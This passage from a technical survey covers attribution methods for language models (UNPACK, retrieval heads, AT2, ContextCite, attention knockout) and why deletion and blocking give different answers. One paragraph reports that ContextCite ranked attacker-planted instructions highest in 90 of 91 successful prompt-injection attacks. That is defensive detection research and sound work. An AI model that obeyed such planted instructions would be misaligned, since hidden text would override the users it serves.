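For a head, the entries $e$ are source positions, $S$ holds the attention scores, $\phi$ is the softmax, and $U_e$ is the vector the head would copy from position $e$. For an MLP, the entries are neurons, $S$ measures how well the input matches each neuron, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U_e$ is the fixed vector neuron $e$ writes.

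UNPACK records the selections $\phi(S)$ and the normalisation divisors during one run and holds them constant. Every component's output is then a fixed mixture of its entries, and every score is a sum over the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream. This makes the model a graph, and UNPACK passes credit backwards through it from the target token's logit to the input.

At the last position, each component's initial credit is the dot product of its output with the direction that raises the target logit relative to the vocabulary average. UNPACK then divides a component's credit $I$ among its entries:

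$$I_e = I\;\frac{\phi(S)_e\,(U_e\cdot d)}{\sum_{e'}\phi(S)_{e'}\,(U_{e'}\cdot d)}$$

At the start, $d$ is the direction that raises the target logit. Further back, it is the output of the attention layer or MLP. Suppose a head has credit 6 and gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to "Mary". If their values of $U_e\cdot d$ are 0.1 and 8.1, multiplying by the attention weights gives 0.09 and 0.81. The credit is split in proportion to these products, so the first token gets 0.6 and "Mary" gets 5.4.

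The credit for a source position then splits equally among three branches, which correspond to Q-, K- and V-composition:

| Branch | What determines an earlier component's share | Where tracing continues |
|---|---|---|
| Query | its part of the attention score, through the query | query position |
| Key | its part of the attention score, through the key | source position |
| Value | its part of the value vector | source position |

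In the example, each branch gets 1.8 in credit. If two earlier components contribute 3 and 1 to the score through the query, they receive 1.35 and 0.45 of the query branch's credit. MLP neurons need only one branch, because the vectors they write are fixed weights. The process repeats until all credit reaches the token embeddings.

Dividing by a sum becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4 add up to 1, so simple division would turn one unit of credit into 5 and −4. UNPACK keeps the divisor from falling below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example the minimum is 7.2, so the credit becomes 0.69 and −0.56. Without a minimum divisor, token scores were barely better than chance in a test on 15 prompts.

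### Testing UNPACK

Chen and colleagues checked the links between components, the longer routes and the token scores separately. They scored links into attention by how much an earlier component's contributions varied across source positions, since adding the same amount to every position's attention score has no effect on the weights. To test the link scores, they subtracted a component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between the link scores and this drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. They tested five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than with a random sample.

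When credit was traced back from heads in the known circuit on GPT-2's name task, the S-inhibition heads ranked first in the name movers' query branch and appeared there in all 100 prompts. In the key branch, their median rank was 10 and they appeared in 48% of traces. This agrees with the path-patching evidence that the S-inhibition heads act through the query.

These rankings leave out the first layer, whose heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. To separate task-specific activity from general activity, Chen and colleagues compared the results with those from prompts that repeat no name. On those prompts, known circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the relevant branches, while first-layer heads appeared about as often. In another GPT-2 circuit, which completes a year with a later one, UNPACK also ranked the known groups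 of components highly once they excluded the first layer. They had no suitable comparison prompt for this circuit, so they could not tell which first-layer credit was specific to the task.

To test the token scores, they set input embeddings to zero one at a time in 300 sentences, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens. Each order gives a curve of the target's probability, and a larger gap between the two curves means better scores. The average gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes and −0.001 for random scores. AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards by a different set of rules, reached 0.066. UNPACK's advantage over information flow routes is negligible on this test.

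Its scores are more informative when the target token matters. When the target in the name task was "John", the first "John" received 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second received 7.3%, which fits the second mention's role in suppressing the name. The second mention's score was negative in three of the five Pythia models, and information flow routes can't produce negative scores.

Using the output's direction also reduced the influence of sinks. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weights alone, the first token had the highest score in 32% of name prompts. With the full rule, it never had the highest score, but it still received 18.8% of the positive credit on average.

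### Finding the heads that retrieve

Another approach keeps the raw weights but reads them only from selected heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy text from a long context. They inserted a sentence, the "needle", into unrelated text and requested its content. A head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle just as the model generates the same token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the set in the needle, its retrieval score is

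$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head. Masking the top 50 heads reduced every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random heads reduced scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1%. When a model invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token, so their attention can indicate a failed retrieval. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same score and aims to improve long-context models by optimising these heads.

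The score misses heads that find relevant text without copying it word for word. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention the tokens of a question $q$ give to a passage $d$:

$$\text{score}_h(q,d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d} A^h_{ij}$$

They used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, to select the heads with the highest scores for passages known to be relevant. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Masking the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, a much larger effect than masking the old set.

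To rank passages, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 heads, or 32 in the 70-billion-parameter model. They subtracted each passage's score for the placeholder question "N/A" to remove attention it receives regardless of the question. The table compares this method with an earlier one that uses all heads. The first pair of columns shows the percentage of relevant passages among the top ten on LongMemEval, and the second shows average ranking quality on BEIR, a collection of search tasks.

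| Model | LongMemEval, all heads | LongMemEval, selected heads | BEIR, all heads | BEIR, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.8 | 86.1 | 46.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3 | 91.8 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2 | 88.3 | 47.1 | 50.1 |

Selecting heads matters most in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on LongMemEval, the dataset that also supplied the questions for choosing heads. On BEIR, the same model scored slightly higher, at 51.9, when it ranked the passages by generating an answer.

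By late 2026, researchers were using such heads inside search systems. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose which search results an AI agent should keep in its context. It selects heads by how much attention the last token of a question gives to answer tokens in 100 inputs. For each search result, it subtracts the attention pattern without the question from the pattern with it, and keeps the positive differences $\Delta_h(u)$ at each token $u$. The score is the entropy of these differences within the passage, divided by its maximum and averaged over heads. Equal differences across four tokens give 1, and a difference at only one token gives 0. The idea is that real evidence involves several words, such as a name, a relation and a date, while an accidental match may involve only one.

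On BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, the agent's success rate rose from 13.8% to 17.2%, and the number of tokens it processed fell from 177,000 to 54,000. With Zhang and colleagues' heads, the success rate in the same comparison was 11.6%. QRAE also stores rejected results and reconsiders them later, so its lead doesn't come from the ranking score alone. One weakness of the score is that it rescales the differences within each passage, so a faint but even response can outrank a strong one.

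Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, use attention to decide what to search for next. They worked with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for search, and selected eight heads in one layer that attend from a question to the clue linking one document to the next. For example, for a question about Princess Augusta's grandmother, the clue "eldest daughter of George II" leads to the document about her father's family.

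Good search results show that these heads respond to relevant text, but not that a particular answer depended on it, since a model can attend to a supporting passage and still answer from what it learned in training.

### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, aimed directly at dependence. Their method, AT2, gives each part of the context, or source, a weighted sum of the attention it receives from the response:

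$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Here $a_{lh}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the tokens in source $s$, averaged over the response tokens. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are the same for every prompt. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the context and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the response's probability. They used 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples, which took about 64,000 runs of the model.

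In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 attended to all three of his field goal distances, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention across all heads gave the highest score to an arbitrary token, but AT2 highlighted the relevant tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2's scores by removing the five highest-scoring sources and by using the scores to predict the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than average attention and gradients on both tests in Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It performed about as well as fitting new scores to each prompt, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the model. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as a single run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Keeping only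 the highest-scoring passages also improved answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires finding two relevant passages among many distractors.

### What a fixed attention pattern leaves out

Value-weighted attention, rollout and information flow routes all treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can credit a token for information it passes on but not for changing where a later head attends. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same limitation.

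This omission can be large. In the persuasion study, much of the passage's effect came from changing how one or two heads divided their attention among the options. A method that holds the persuaded model's attention weights fixed would not count that part of the effect.

UNPACK sends credit through queries and keys, but it doesn't recalculate the softmax to measure how much they changed the weights. Its split into equal thirds is a convention. A query part can receive credit even when it has no effect on the attention weights. For example, if there are only two sources and the part raises both their scores from 2 to 5, the weights stay the same, but the part gets three fifths of the credit in the query branch because it supplies three fifths of each score. This may contribute to the first layer's high credit on every prompt, though Chen and colleagues have not tested this.

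AT2 learns from runs in which the model recomputes its attention after part of the context is removed, so its training data include these effects. But its scores can reflect them only through attention from the response to the source. If no head attends directly from the response to a passage, AT2 scores that passage zero, even if the passage changed the keys that determined the answer.

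## Measuring dependence by removing or blocking context

Deleting a passage and running the model again measures the passage's total effect on the answer, including effects that pass through other tokens. A narrower test keeps the passage but blocks chosen positions from attending to it. The two tests can give different results for the same token, because a position often holds information that earlier layers moved there from other positions.

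### ContextCite

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) try to find which parts of a context cause a model to make a given statement, which differs from finding text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence caused the answer even if nothing in the context supports it.

Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
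2. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal probability. Run the model on what remains and record the probability $f(v)$ of the original response, where $v_s$ is 1 if source $s$ is still there and 0 if not. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Fit a linear model to the log-odds of the response:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_s w_s v_s$$

The weight $w_s$ is the source's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

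Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to judge such scores. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effects of random deletions. It adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each deletion, then takes the rank correlation across deletions between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response.

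With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one source at a time. Average attention came close in Llama-3-8B but did poorly in Phi-3-mini. ContextCite can also expose instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. It gave the highest score to the planted text in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In one apparent failure on Phi-3-mini, it attributed a refusal to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. But the model refused to summarise that article even without the attack, so the attribution was probably right.

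*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite with three later methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley averages a token's contribution over different combinations of other tokens. The table shows results on TyDi QA, where the context is a Wikipedia article.

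| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 0.56 |

In the main comparison, ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models on all three datasets. Trinh and colleagues point out that ContextCite has an advantage on this metric because it fits its scores to the same kind of random deletion that LDS uses. No method consistently had the largest top-1 drop. Exact leave-one-out scores would give the largest possible top-1 drop, so AttriBoT's approximation must often miss the most influential source in Llama, and ContextCite must often miss it in Qwen.

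### The number of runs

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, but the runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the response. Exact leave-one-out scores require one run per source, which means an average of 166 runs per TyDi QA article if each sentence is a source. The number of runs ContextCite needs should grow in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sources.

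Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that leave-one-out scores can also be cheaper under certain conditions. They replace deletion with a dial for each token, which gradually masks it from attention. The model's output is then a smooth function of the dials. If the higher-order terms of its Taylor expansion shrink fast enough, the number of evaluations needed to estimate every score to within about $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

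$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, but halving the error slightly more than doubles it. Liaw and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better. Each evaluation computes derivatives as well as the output, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run. In Llama-3.2-1B, the terms shrank in a way consistent with the assumption.

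### Two sources that state the same fact

Suppose two sources state the same fact. The log-odds of the response are 4 if at least one source is in the context, and −1 if neither is.

| Sources kept | Actual log-odds | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5.25 |
| First only | 4 | 2.75 |
| Second only | 4 | 2.75 |
| Neither | −1 | 0.25 |

Deleting either source alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. A linear fit to all four cases, without the LASSO penalty, gives each source a weight of 2.5, which is the average of the 5 it adds when the other source is absent and the 0 it adds when the other is present.

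The score of 0 means that removing this source has no effect as long as the other is there. The 2.5 is the source's average effect when the other is there half the time. Deleting both copies of the fact lowers the log-odds by 5, which here equals the sum of the two weights. With three copies, each weight is only 1.25, because the other two are both absent in just a quarter of the subsets, and the sum is 3.75. Repeating a fact often enough can therefore make every copy look unimportant.

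The usual measures barely reveal the linear fit's error. On these four cases, the fit has an LDS of 0.82 even though it wrongly predicts that deleting one source lowers the log-odds by 2.5. The top-1 drop is 0 whichever source ranks first, while the top-2 drop is about 1.3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the fit on a few held-out deletions, and warn that it may fail when many sources contain the same information.

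Long documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. For 19.5% of the questions in their test sample, a required fact also appeared outside the marked evidence. Two human reviewers found additional copies in a small sample, which suggests the true rate is nearer 30%.

They then covered parts of the documents and reran four models, each on 25 to 32 questions that it had answered correctly and whose evidence had a copy elsewhere in the input. With only the marked evidence covered, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% with every known copy covered. For about half of the answers, covering only the marked evidence would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

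ContextCite divided the credit much as expected from the example. When a fact had copies, the marked evidence scored about a third of what it did as the only source. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source would.

Yuan and colleagues also tried finding the copies automatically and covering them together. In three models, this closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked evidence and covering every annotated copy. Covering all the copies tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model read.

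### When the model already knows the answer

Deleting a source from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the model may still predict a fact without the source. If the log-odds of the answer are 4 with the source and 3.5 without it, the source scores 0.5, however clearly it states the answer. A low score can therefore mean either that the source is irrelevant or that the model had already learned the same information.

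Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents to control what the models knew. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context containing three passages from that collection and three from a collection they had held back. Then they compared how each attribution method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning.

Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking, and two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so agreement was sometimes close to chance. After fine-tuning, scores tended to fall for the three methods that use the response's probability. TokenShapley's scores, which come from internal vectors, changed only slightly overall.

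Trinh and colleagues treat these changes as failures of attribution, which is correct if a score should measure whether a passage supports the answer. But a score meant to measure how much this model needed the passage should change once the model has learned the material.

They also used each method's scores to guess whether a passage's influence came from the prompt or from training. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. The labels recorded only whether each passage came from the training collection. A model can still read such a passage from the prompt, so this test doesn't establish which source it used on a particular question. Running the model with no context is a useful check, because if it gives the same answer, that answer must be available without the passages.

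Repetition and prior knowledge also explain why leave-one-out scores can disagree with human judgements of evidence. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a method to predict leave-one-out scores from attention in models that choose among fixed answers without writing text. In 20 of 24 models, the text this method ranked highest matched human-marked evidence more often than the text with the highest leave-one-out score. The two methods roughly tied when removing one piece of text could change the prediction, but the learned method did better when evidence was duplicated or the model could answer without the context.

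It was also much faster. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long, and ContextCite with 128 runs took 68 to 88 times. But it could find evidence for the right answer even when the model answered wrongly, so agreement with human readers doesn't measure what the model relied on.

### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used a different test, attention knockout, to follow information between positions. They prompted GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J with text such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple". To stop the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, they set the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity in every head of several consecutive layers. The softmax then gives those positions no weight.

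Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently collects the relation "is owned by" first, then uses it to retrieve the owner from the subject, which is consistent with earlier layers building the query.

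Later researchers used the same method to test more specific routes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked links between repeated words in lists, and Gandikota and colleagues blocked links from text to an image, as described under entity binding.

Blocking a position also changes how much the head reads from all the others, because the remaining weights still have to sum to one. If a head's weighted average is $r$, and it gives weight $A$ to a position with value $v$, then after blocking that position the average becomes

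$$r' = \frac{r - A v}{1-A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r' - r = \frac{A}{1-A}\,(r-v)$$

*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the first formula, with a small constant for numerical stability, to decide which stored tokens a model can discard. Blocking a position has a large effect on the head only if the position gets substantial attention and its value differs from what the head already reads on average.

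Attention sinks are a problem for this test. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a first token whose value is almost zero. Blocking that token multiplies all the other weights by ten, so the output of a nearly inactive head grows tenfold. The prediction may get worse even though the first token supplied almost no information. When Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled filter heads, they avoided this problem by sending all of those heads' attention to the beginning-of-sequence token.

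### The position read and the text relied on

Geva and colleagues applied GPT-2's output layer to its layer 40 vector at "Man" in "Iron Man" and got words such as "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". A later head that attends to "Man" can therefore retrieve facts about Iron Man, which also depend on the word "Iron". Similarly, a label token in a few-shot prompt can store the class of the sentence before it.

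Part of this information comes from the model's weights. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the output of ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token, the share of related words among the 50 strongest fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention outputs there lowered the share by less than 30%. The relative contributions of MLPs and attention may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which blocks the outputs of whole modules, reports that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at this position in Qwen-based models.

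Deletion and knockout can give different results. Suppose a prompt contains "The clinic closes at noon." Early layers copy the closing time to the full stop, and the last position reads it from there.

| Intervention | Expected effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Delete "noon" | large |
| Block the last position from attending to "noon" | none |
| Block the last position from attending to the full stop | large |
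| Block every later position from attending to "noon", in all layers | large |
| Delete the full stop | small, if another token can collect the time instead |

The model reads the full stop but relies on "noon". The first and fourth interventions are almost the same test. In a model with a causal mask, preventing every later position from attending to a token in all layers removes all of that token's influence on those positions, just as deleting it does. The only difference is that blocking lets the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers.

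The timing of the blocking also matters. While processing text, models store the keys and values at each position so they don't have to recompute them. If a token's stored keys and values are hidden after the model has processed the rest of the text, later positions still hold what they copied from that token. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) discusses this problem for records that become outdated, and warns that recomputing the later positions may also remove relations that other questions need.

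*Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a memory that can avoid the problem because deleting a stored block leaves the memory exactly as if the model had never encoded that block. Before deletion, the model correctly retrieved a planted fact 3% to 82% of the time, depending on the setting. Deleting the block that held the fact reduced this to at most 0.3%, while deleting a neighbouring block changed accuracy by no more than four percentage points.

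The difference between positions and text also affects how to interpret positional bias. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used gradients to measure how much the vector at each position contributes to the next-word prediction, layer by layer. They slid a ten-word window across texts so that the same words appeared at every position. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total contribution in early layers, and their share rose with depth. The first two positions had a smaller advantage, which faded after the early layers. The pattern was almost identical for shuffled words, with a correlation above 0.99.

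In the final layer, nearly all the importance was at the last position. A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at that position, so by the final layer any information it uses from earlier words has to be there. The low scores for the other nine words therefore don't mean that the models ignored them. The scores measure where the information is at each depth, and testing which words it came from would require deleting words.

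Text that the model has written can hold information from the context in the same way. Suppose a document gives a birth year and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the document through the first sentence, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the first stays in place when the method scores the second.

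### Unnatural inputs and compensation

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite deletes about half of the sources in each run, so it may often create such errors. Single words depend on each other more than sentences do, which may be why ContextCite's LDS was lower when the sources were words.

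Replacing text with padding, as in the persuasion study, keeps the length the same, but padding is also unusual input. One control is to remove unrelated text of the same size. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines with the same total area as the evidence, 3.7% to 10.1% of correct answers changed. Only effects well above this level are good evidence that the content of the covered text mattered.

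Knockout leaves the words intact, but it can put the network in an unusual state, and other heads can make up for the lost connection. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, blocking the gaze heads from the image did little harm until Gandikota and colleagues also blocked a second route to the answer. So a small effect from blocking one route doesn't show that the model normally makes little use of it.

Keeping only the selected text is a useful complement to removing it. Trinh and colleagues found that giving Qwen3 32B only the three passages that TracLLM scored highest raised its accuracy as much as giving it the whole context. Removing those three passages lost only 44% of that gain, so the rest of the context could partly replace them.
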